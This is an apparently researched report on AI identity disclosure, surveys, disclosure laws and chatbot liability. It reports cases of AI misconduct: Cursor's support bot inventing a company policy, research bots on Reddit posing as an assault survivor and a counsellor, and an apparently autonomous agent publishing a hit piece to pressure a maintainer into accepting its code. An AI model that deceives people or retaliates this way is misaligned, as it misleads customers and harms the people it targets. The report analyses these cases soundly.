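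Unlike someone who receives a sales call, the customer with the boots started the chat herself because she needs to know about her refund. If the shop has no phone line, leaving means going without an answer. The most reliable effect of identity disclosure is that some people decline to talk to a machine, which is of little use to her. Unless the notice leads her to check the policy, it mainly lets the shop say that it warned her.

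## Surveys and incidents from everyday life

Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how important it was to them to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. About three quarters (76%) said it was extremely or very important, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could do it. So at least 64% of adults (76% minus 12%) consider this ability very important but are not very confident that they have it.

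### What people say in surveys

The share of people who say they feel able to spot AI depends partly on the answer choices pollsters offer. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) describe surveys that asked questions similar to Pew's. All three surveys covered US adults.

| Survey | Question | More confident answers | Less confident answers |
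|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 people | How confident are you of telling whether AI or people made pictures, video and text? | Extremely or very 12%, somewhat 35% | Not too or not at all 53% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 people | How confident are you of telling whether AI generated text, images or video? | Very 16%, somewhat 41% | Not very or not at all 34%, not sure 10% |
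| YouGov, April 2026, 1,082 people | How often could you tell a real person's voice from an AI voice? | Always or usually 31%, sometimes 26% | Rarely or never 25%, not sure 18% |
| YouGov, same survey | How often could you tell a person's text from AI text? | Always or usually 25%, sometimes 27% | Rarely or never 28%, not sure 20% |

Verasight concludes that most Americans feel able to spot AI content, while Pew concludes that most don't have much confidence that they can. The conclusions differ mainly in how they classify people who are "somewhat" confident. Counting those people as confident gives 57% for Verasight and 47% for Pew, and the different answer options or samples could easily explain the remaining 10-point gap. Pew's sample is probably the best of the three, because Pew recruits people through random sampling of home addresses. YouGov surveys volunteers and weights their answers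 to match the adult population.

The doubters seem to have a realistic view of their abilities. In Jones and Bergen's text games, judges usually picked the best-disguised model over a real person as the human. YouGov's respondents were a little more confident about voices than about text, which fits the finding that people caught machines more often in spoken conversation. But YouGov asked about finished content, and someone who can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote an article might do better in a chat, where she can ask questions. The closest figure for chats comes from a poll that Talker Research conducted for the web-publishing company WordPress VIP, in which 56% were confident they could tell whether they were chatting with an AI or a human.

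None of these surveys measures how often people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Pew asks people for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI, and the share answering at least several times a day rose from 31% in June 2025 to 36% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A customer who mistakes a bot for an employee would not count that chat, so the increase could be because people use AI more or because they notice it more.

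AnywhereWorks' *How do consumers really feel about AI in customer service?* reports a poll of 6,000 consumers in which 38% said they had phoned a company believing they were talking to a person and then realised it was an automated system. 81% thought companies should disclose when they use AI instead of people. AnywhereWorks has a commercial interest in customer service, and "automated" may include recorded menus as well as AI, so the 38% is a rough guide at best.

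The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in settings such as medicine, courts, schools and benefits. A right like this would let the customer with the boots ask for a person after she learned that Alex was a bot. With only a label, she can either stay in the chat or leave it.

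Pew asked half of its sample to imagine a helpful chat with a customer service representative who later turned out to be a chatbot. Finding out would make 41% feel worse about the experience and 6% feel better, while 53% said it would make no difference. The imagined chatbot solved the problem, so those who would feel worse would have lost nothing by trusting it. They may mind the deception, or the idea that the company didn't think they were worth an employee's time.

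Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* found that 71% would think less of a political candidate if they learned the candidate had used AI to write a speech they liked, but only 38% would like a song less if they learned AI had created it. A speech is supposed to tell voters what the candidate thinks, which may be why AI involvement matters more there. If so, a support chat is closer to the song, since most people mainly want their problem solved. However, respondents were predicting their reactions to imaginary events, and people may react differently to a real one, particularly if the bot was wrong.

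### A support agent called Sam

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI tool that helps programmers write code, began logging some users out when they switched devices. Fortune reports that users who asked customer support about this received an email from "Sam", a bot, which said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The bot had made up the policy.

Many people who dealt with Sam apparently believed it was human, according to AI Global Tech (2025), and nothing in its style seems to have suggested otherwise. The truth came out because a user posted Sam's answer on Reddit and the discussion site Hacker News, where other programmers objected to the policy and Cursor's staff eventually saw it. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), the company replied on Reddit three hours later that the answer was wrong and had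 come from "a front-line AI support bot". By then, several users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and one wrote that their workplace was "purging it completely".

eWeek identifies the author of that reply as Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor. Truell later apologised on Hacker News, said that the user had received a refund, and explained that a change meant to improve security had caused the logouts by accident. Cursor thus did most of what Kiener would ask of a responsible party, whereas Air Canada had disputed responsibility for its chatbot's false statement in *Moffatt*. Customers directed their anger at the company, as the experiments on service failures would predict. No employee became a moral crumple zone, perhaps because no employee had taken part in the exchange.

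Cursor reportedly lost subscribers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Some users gave up a tool they might have kept if they had known the truth, and those who believed Sam had no reason to expect a fix.

Truell also promised that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails from then on, but a label might not have prevented the trouble. The customer with the boots can compare Alex's promise with a published returns policy. Sam's users had no published policy to check, because the one Sam described didn't exist. A label might have led them to doubt the answer and ask for a person, but that would have helped only if a person had been available. Otherwise they would still have had to choose between believing Sam and waiting for the company to correct it.

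Cursor still used automated support after the episode. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that by December the company was using AI to handle 80% of its own employees' support tickets.

### Invented people on a debating forum

On r/changemyview, a section of Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there to test whether the comments could change people's minds. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says the project was undisclosed and used dozens of accounts.

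According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, bots posted more than a thousand comments, in some of which they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers who believed these comments were wrong about the writer's experiences as well as about whether the writer was human.

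An AI label might have mattered more here than it did for the political arguments in the persuasion experiments. An account of surviving an assault is persuasive because someone lived through it, so a reader can't judge it on its content alone. A label would have made it clear to readers that the story was false.

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes their email to the forum's moderators, in which they apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's spam filters had already hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts from other users. This evidently did not lead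 anyone to discover the experiment.

People had designed the experiment and checked the comments before posting them, so there was no responsibility gap. The disagreement was about what they had to answer for, and to whom. The university at first stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A spokesperson then told Engadget that the university would investigate and review its procedures, and that the researchers had decided not to publish their results (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

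Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said that the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was no question that the experiment was unethical.

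The team had said that asking for consent in advance would be impractical, and people who know they are in a study of hidden bots will indeed look for bots. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using an archive of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

The forum's members lost no money, but they spent time replying candidly to people who did not exist, and a real survivor who posts there may now face more suspicion. The decision not to publish was a reasonable penalty for the researchers, but it also means that the public may never see what they learned by deceiving the members.

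### An attack with no known author

In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, knew that the account was an AI, or at least that it looked like one. He turned the code down because the project required a human contributor. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, considered the contribution clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile was full of crabs, lobsters and shrimps, which are a kind of mascot for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

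The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his earlier contributions, built a story about his supposed hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. In a later post, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to shame him into accepting its changes.

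Shambaugh already believed he was dealing with an AI, so a label would have told him nothing new. He needed to know who was running the agent, but the operator did not come forward for some days. Meanwhile, the agent remained active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

There was also some doubt about how much of this an AI had done by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and points out that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, contained a lot of activity by humans pretending to be AI. A person with a grudge could have written the post, or told the agent to write it, and let the AI be blamed.

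The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to software on its own, denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and apologised to Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* summarises the operator's account, in which the agent ran on a schedule with very little supervision.

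This account may be true, but a guilty operator would also want people to believe it. In Carro and Lagnado's hacking stories, people blamed the human much less when the AI had chosen the crime, so an operator could hope to avoid much of the blame by saying that the agent thought of it. On Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view, even if the account is true, the operator is still responsible for releasing the agent and then not watching it.

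An anonymous confession provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability. Shambaugh received an explanation and an apology, but he could not easily question the operator, and it is hard to impose consequences on someone whose name is unknown. Shambaugh himself suffered most of the harm. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* says that going public came at a "tremendous cost to his privacy". The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the affair because it attributed quotations to him that an AI had fabricated.

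### An AI that was allegedly people

Customers of Nate, an American shopping app, may have mistaken human work for an AI's. The app offered to buy goods from any online shop with one click and "without human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans*. Shoppers could store their card and address with Nate and never fill in another form. US prosecutors say that contract workers were filling in the forms. Morris (2025) reports that these workers were in the Philippines and Romania.

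On 9 April 2025, prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, filed parallel actions against Albert Saniger, Nate's founder and former chief executive (Holland & Knight, 2025). The criminal charges are securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger allegedly raised more than $40 million from investors by making false statements about the app's AI (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). According to the indictment, the share of orders the app automated was "effectively zero" (Inside Retail, *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). A court would have to decide whether these accusations are true.

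Both actions concern what Saniger told investors. The difference between software and staff was worth a lot of money to them because software can place a million orders for little more than it costs to place a thousand, while a company that relies on people has to keep hiring as orders grow. The shoppers' loss is harder to quantify. Many presumably received what they had ordered, and a careful worker may well have made fewer mistakes than the AI systems of the time.

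But a shopper might be willing to let software, though not a stranger, see that she is buying a pregnancy test or a book about divorce. If the allegations are true, she had no chance to make that choice. She could have trusted the app's accuracy the right amount and still trusted its privacy too much. An "AI" label would only have repeated the false claim. She would have needed a label saying that a person was going to place her order.

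### Deceptions that nobody discovers

These four cases became public because someone discovered, revealed or alleged what the other party was. Cases where no one did are missing, and they probably differ from the known ones.

| Incident | How it came to light | A similar case that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Sam | A user posted the false policy in public, and the company denied it | A bot misleads one customer about her own refund |
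| r/changemyview | The researchers told the moderators | A political campaign does the same and tells nobody |
| matplotlib | The account looked artificial, and its target wrote about the attack | An agent with an ordinary profile gets its code accepted |
| Nate | US authorities accused the founder of misleading investors | A company makes the same false claim only to shoppers |

Neither Sam nor the Zurich accounts were exposed by a user recognising an AI from its writing. Cursor's customers were also unusually likely to find out, because they were programmers who share complaints on the same few websites. A shop's customers rarely compare chats, so if Alex promises a hundred people refunds they are not due, each may think the misunderstanding was their own.

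When one kind of deception comes to light more easily than another, the rarer kind can look more common. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in ten deceptions by companies becomes public but only one in a thousand by swindlers. Ten known company cases would then stand for about 100 real ones, and a single known swindle for about 1,000. A reader of the news would think companies were the main problem.

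Surveys can only count the deceptions people know about. Public First's *Is the internet starting to feel less human?* reports that 68% of British adults had taken AI content for something real or human and later discovered their mistake. Among people aged 65 and over, 61% said that AI content had never fooled them, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 24. Older people may see less AI content, or they may discover fewer of their mistakes. The article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, and it ends by mentioning a company's tool for proving that a user is human, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

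We can't estimate an error rate from incidents either, because a bot's correct answers don't make the news. Sam may have given thousands of good answers before the bad one, or it may have been wrong all week about things people cared less about. Incidents also can't show what a label would have changed, since each happened under only one set of conditions.

### People taken for machines

The opposite mistake, taking a person for an AI, is easier to learn about because the person always knows that they are human. Slashdot's *Call center workers are tired of being mistaken for AI* quotes Bloomberg's June 2025 interviews with call-centre workers in Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States whom callers had repeatedly mistaken for AI. One American worker, Seth, said that callers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI. One caller tested him for about 20 minutes with questions about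 his hobbies, his fishing trips and the kind of rod he used. Seth began to wonder whether she was herself an AI trying to learn how to be human.

Once a week may be a small share of Seth's calls. If he takes 40 calls a day, five days a week, he hears the question in one call out of 200, or 0.5%. The 40 is a guess, but the result is somewhat below the share of crisis counselling conversations in which clients suspected AI. Other callers may have the same suspicion but just get ruder or hang up, and neither figure would include those who never mention AI.

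Much of the hostility seems to come from what happens before the call reaches a person. Futurism describes Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express and often hears customers shout "Speak to a representative!" at her, although she is one. Many of them have just dealt with an AI or a recorded message. The company saves money by automating the start of the call, but the worker faces the resulting anger. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone in that a person takes the blame for a machine, but here it happens because callers think that she is the machine.

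Lindsey sometimes coughs or giggles to show callers she is human, or asks what they would like her to say. In 2025 a cough was fairly good evidence, because the voice systems Li and colleagues tested seldom made such sounds. If more companies add these sounds to their bots, as the freight company in Xu and colleagues' trial did, human staff will have to find other ways to prove they are human.

Being taken for an AI may do more than upset a worker, as the lower earnings of "AI" players in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game suggest. Call-centre workers don't bargain for points, but 20 minutes of questions about fishing rods takes time from the next caller, and a customer who won't believe she is talking to a person may ignore good advice. Interviews with a few workers can't show how often this happens, though false accusations are likely to be common wherever most counterparts are human.

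Reliable AI labels would therefore help people who never see them. If every bot identified itself, callers could take an unlabelled agent for a human, and Lindsey could stop coughing. Partial labelling helps much less. In the boots example, where 60% of agents called Alex are bots, labelling half of the bots would lower the chance that an unlabelled Alex is a bot only to 43%:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.43

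A human Alex would still face a good deal of suspicion, caused by bots whose deployers had left off the label.

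## Laws, rulings and disclaimers

EU law has required companies to identify most chatbots as AI since 2 August 2026. Laws of this kind govern disclosure, but who pays when a chatbot is wrong depends mostly on older rules about careless statements, defective products and contracts.

### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A shop that commissions a bot and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider as well as a deployer. If the shop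 rents a ready-made bot under the supplier's brand, the duty falls on the supplier.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The guidelines say the duty is meant to prevent overreliance and let people calibrate their trust. The trials of labels offer only modest evidence that labels achieve this, since the effect of identity labels on people's judgement was less consistent than their effect on whether people left the conversation.

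The Commission wants to limit the exception for obvious cases to those where "almost no doubt" remains. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk bot whose replies people may take for human does not. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised an unlabelled chatbot, so a company might call that case obvious. The Commission would still require a label if the public could use the bot and vulnerable people might find it less obvious that they were dealing with an AI. European companies must therefore label many chatbots that most users would recognise anyway.

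One prominent notice at the start will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and complaints handling. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the bot an "assistant" or announcing that "Services on this website use AI". A bot must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks. Many of the models in *RealityTest* often failed to do so when playing a role.

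The duty does not cover an employee who properly reviews an AI's drafts and sends them herself. A company is not exempt merely because a human could step in, but it will be hard to check whether a review was proper. If an employee has only a few seconds per draft, the company may still use her review as a reason to leave off the label, and she may then take the blame for the mistakes she missed.

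On the Commission's reading, AI agents have to disclose more than chatbots do, because they must be designed to reveal whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. That would have been useful to Scott Shambaugh when an unknown operator's agent attacked him in a blog post, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous would have a reason to remove the disclosure.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, but the fine does not reimburse a customer who relied on a wrong answer.

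### California's two approaches

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, covers much less. It prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if whoever uses the bot also intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). A shop that passes Alex off as an employee therefore doesn't break this law if it honestly believes what Alex tells customers.

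The definitions narrow the Act further. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*, "online" refers to public-facing websites and applications, which seems to exclude ordinary phone calls. A "bot" is an account where all or almost all of the activity does not come from a person. A scammer who uses software for small talk but writes the important messages himself might fall outside that definition.

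Victims cannot sue under the Act itself, but Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests they might try California's unfair competition law. A bill to amend the Act, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

California's newer law, AB 1609, applies regardless of intent. It became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue when they deal with customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must clearly disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking it is. The disclosure has to be in the same medium as the conversation, so a line on a website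 would not cover a phone call.

European and Californian law may differ on bots that leave most customers unsure whether they are human. In Europe, such a bot needs a label, because it isn't obvious that it is an AI. In California, the company could argue that it misled nobody, since being unsure is different from believing that the bot is human. The law's wording allows this argument, though a court might reject it, particularly if the bot has a human name and photograph.

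AB 1609 also requires companies to let customers ask for a human agent during business hours through a simple command or menu choice. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and an hour in total. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and the law exempts some businesses entirely, including credit reporting agencies.

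The bill originally set a five-minute limit. The Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that such limits were too rigid and that gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's goals. Legislators relaxed the limits and dropped a requirement that companies handle complaints about not reaching a person. A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, according to *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The union has an interest in keeping human agents employed, though customers may want that too.

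In the boots example, the customer loses 0.75 on average from a human agent's errors and 2 from checking the policy. Once she knows that Alex is a bot, she should ask for a person if waiting would lose her less than the difference, 1.25. If the 2 represents the two minutes the check takes, that means a wait of less than 75 seconds. Cursor's customers had no published policy to check, so someone in their position would have reason to wait much longer.

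Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. These amounts are trivial for a company of this size unless courts count each conversation as a separate violation. As with Article 50, none of this money compensates the customer.

New York City may also regulate the quality of the help. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that a rule proposed on 20 October would require disclosure, access to a person and help in a "reasonable and timely manner". The rule would also bar automated systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, failing to disclose an automated system at the start would be a deceptive trade practice, even if the system were only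 a phone menu. The rule was still a proposal in early November, when Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, quoted a lawyer who expected such laws to reduce the savings from automation but not to end automation itself.

Texas already requires government agencies to disclose when consumers are dealing with an AI. House Bill 914 would extend this requirement to businesses from 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. The bill has been filed for the 2027 session but has not yet passed.

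The table applies the three existing laws to situations like the earlier examples. It assumes that the company and customer are located where each law applies and that the company is large enough for AB 1609 to cover it. Some answers are uncertain because courts have not yet decided such cases.

| Situation | Article 50 | BOT Act | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A support bot called Alex makes an honest mistake about a refund | Label required | Probably does not apply | Label required if people are likely to think Alex is human |
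| A humanlike voice bot sells loans by phone | Label required | Probably does not apply | Label probably required |
| A campaign's bots pose as voters on a forum and lie to influence an election | Label required | Label required | Does not apply |
| An employee properly reviews and sends an AI's drafts | No label required | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Human workers secretly do the work of an "AI" shopping app | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

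### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on who pays for a chatbot's mistake concerns a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the actual rule, which was that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused it.

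The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summed up the effect of this argument as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and people often remember that summary as the airline's own words. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

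When an employer's liability depends on an employee's wrongful act, a chatbot's error raises a problem, because software cannot commit a wrongful act. Rivers resolved this by finding the airline itself at fault for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The same reasoning would apply if customers couldn't tell whether a human or a bot had written the answer.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on its website. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, but Rivers still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. The decision does not mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so it gives little guidance on how such a warning would have affected the ruling.

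Rivers also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected the airline. Air Canada said its terms did so but never produced them, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. A company that produced its terms might succeed, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

Moffatt won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal made two C$10 addition errors that both reduced the award, so the damages should have been C$670.88. The decision came about fifteen months after the first refund application.

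The boots customer might win on the same principle but recover little. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put a person where she would have been without the false statement. If Alex had told her the truth, she would have store credit and the money she later spent, whereas she now has store credit and whatever that money bought. She would need to show a further loss, such as an overdraft charge, or find a way to hold the shop to its promise under contract law.

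Warnings helped the defendant in a later defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected Walters's claim. It decided that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors. The journalist had also quickly found out that the statement was false. A customer who asks a shop's bot about the shop's own policy has more reason to believe the answer than the journalist did.

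### Injuries and defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. A victim still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

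The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help Moffatt or the customer with the boots. It is more relevant to someone who falls ill after following a health app's advice.

Even then, a court may have to decide whether the software was defective or merely gave bad information. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The revised directive likewise does not treat information as a product. But an AI system generates its advice while it is running, so a victim could argue that a dangerous answer is a malfunction.

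Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude this liability, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can still reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so a manufacturer has some reason to point to a warning the victim ignored. Europeans still depend mainly on national law to recover financial losses caused by a bot's mistakes.

### Notices that tell customers to check

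"AI can make mistakes" is a description of the system, whereas "We accept no liability for AI errors" is an attempt to settle who pays for them. Many contracts combine the two by requiring the customer to verify every answer.

How well a disclaimer works depends on who the customer is. According to the British law firm EM Law (2026), a business that agrees that AI output may be inaccurate could lose the right under English law to sue over inaccuracies. Terms that exclude liability must still pass a reasonableness test, and specific terms are more likely to pass than general ones.

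Consumers have more protection. Digital content they buy must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and a contract cannot take these rights away. The boots customer did not buy Alex, so these rights may not help her. But English law makes unfair consumer notices unenforceable, so she could challenge the shop's disclaimer.

Even an unenforceable disclaimer may put off customers who don't know it is unenforceable. A valid disclaimer may change who pays for an error without changing what customers do. The table shows this for the original boots example, where the bot is wrong 15% of the time, an error costs 15 and a check costs 2. It assumes the customer knows Alex is a bot, understands her rights and can claim compensation at no cost.

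| Legal effect of the notice | Customer's average loss if she relies | Shop's average payment if she relies | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the shop pays in full | 0 | 2.25 | Rely |
| Her compensation falls by a quarter | 0.56 | 1.69 | Rely |
| Her compensation falls by half | 1.13 | 1.13 | Rely |
| She gets no compensation | 2.25 | 0 | Check, for 2.00 |

She has a reason to check only if the notice removes more than 89% of her compensation (2 ÷ 2.25). If it removes less, she still doesn't check, and the notice just moves part of the loss from the shop to her. Few people would spend fifteen months pursuing a small refund. A customer who would never claim already bears the whole loss, so she should check as soon as she knows that Alex is a bot.

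### Does disclosure protect the company?

Some people worry that labels protect companies. A label might do this by removing legal liability, making the customer look careless, or discouraging her from complaining. The evidence differs for each effect.

A company that properly labels its bot can still owe compensation for a wrong answer. The BOT Act's protection for someone who discloses a bot covers only liability under the same section. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* also includes a provision that the Act's duties add to those under other laws. AB 1609 likewise leaves a company's other legal duties in place, and the European Commission says that Article 50 does not displace consumer law.

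A notice is more likely to help a company argue that the customer was careless. Negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, and many legal systems reduce compensation for people who contributed to their own loss. Mock jurors put most of the fault on a man who had ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor, although he had other reasons to be careful. In *Walters*, the court gave weight to warnings, but that was a defamation case. In *Moffatt*, however, Rivers did not expect customers to double-check an airline's own chatbot.

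Much should depend on the disclaimer's wording. "This AI often gets sale items wrong" warns the customer that the answer about her boots is unreliable, whereas "You are chatting with an AI" does not. She would also find it harder to explain why she ignored the more specific warning. This creates an awkward incentive, because the warning that helps customers most may also give the company its best defence. However, that warning would also be evidence that the company knew about the fault and left it in place.

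Even a plain identity label could help a company defend itself in court. The Commission says that labels exist to prevent overreliance, so the company's lawyer could argue that a customer who saw one and relied on the bot anyway had ignored its purpose. Blame leakage, the shift of an AI's share of the blame to the victim or user, would make some jurors receptive to this argument.

There is very little evidence on whether disclosure discourages complaints, because the trials of labels mostly measured trust, opinions and purchases. Customers in the Göttingen experiments forgave a failing chatbot more readily when they knew it was a chatbot, so disclosure could reduce complaints. But people also tend to blame a company more when its machine fails, which could have the opposite effect. A large retailer could test this by showing the notice to a random half of its customers and comparing how many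 in each half asked for their money after receiving a wrong answer.

### Disclosure as a right

Some people would want disclosure even if it never improved their decisions. Suppose a café makes its vegetable soup with chicken stock. A vegetarian may enjoy the soup and come to no physical harm, but she has still been denied a choice that mattered to her. Someone who has just lost her grandmother may not want to discuss the death with a machine, or may find a machine easier to talk to. Either way, she has a reason to know whether she is talking to a machine before she starts typing.

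The Commission takes a similar view when it refers to a "right to be informed" and lists dignity and autonomy among the values that transparency protects. This is a better argument for labelling a chatbot that is already nearly obvious than the hope that a label will change behaviour. It also fits surveys in which large majorities say they want to be able to tell whether they are dealing with AI.

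A right to know can have drawbacks. In one of the disclosure experiments, readers found accurate health information slightly less credible and learned a little less from it when it carried an AI label. Supporters of the right can accept drawbacks of this size, as they accept that some patients will turn down a good treatment after hearing its risks. They would probably find it harder to accept a label that kept many people from urgent help.

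They also need to decide what people have a right to know. Europe's exemption for drafts that an employee reviews and sends makes sense if people have a right to know whom they are talking to, but it is hard to defend if the right is to know who chose the words. A bereaved customer might mind an AI-written condolence just as much when an employee sent it.

If disclosure is the customer's right, it seems unfair for the company to use it against her. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that an identity label alone is not evidence that a customer was careless. AB 1609 preserves a company's other duties but has no such rule, so the company can still argue in court that a customer who saw the label should have checked.
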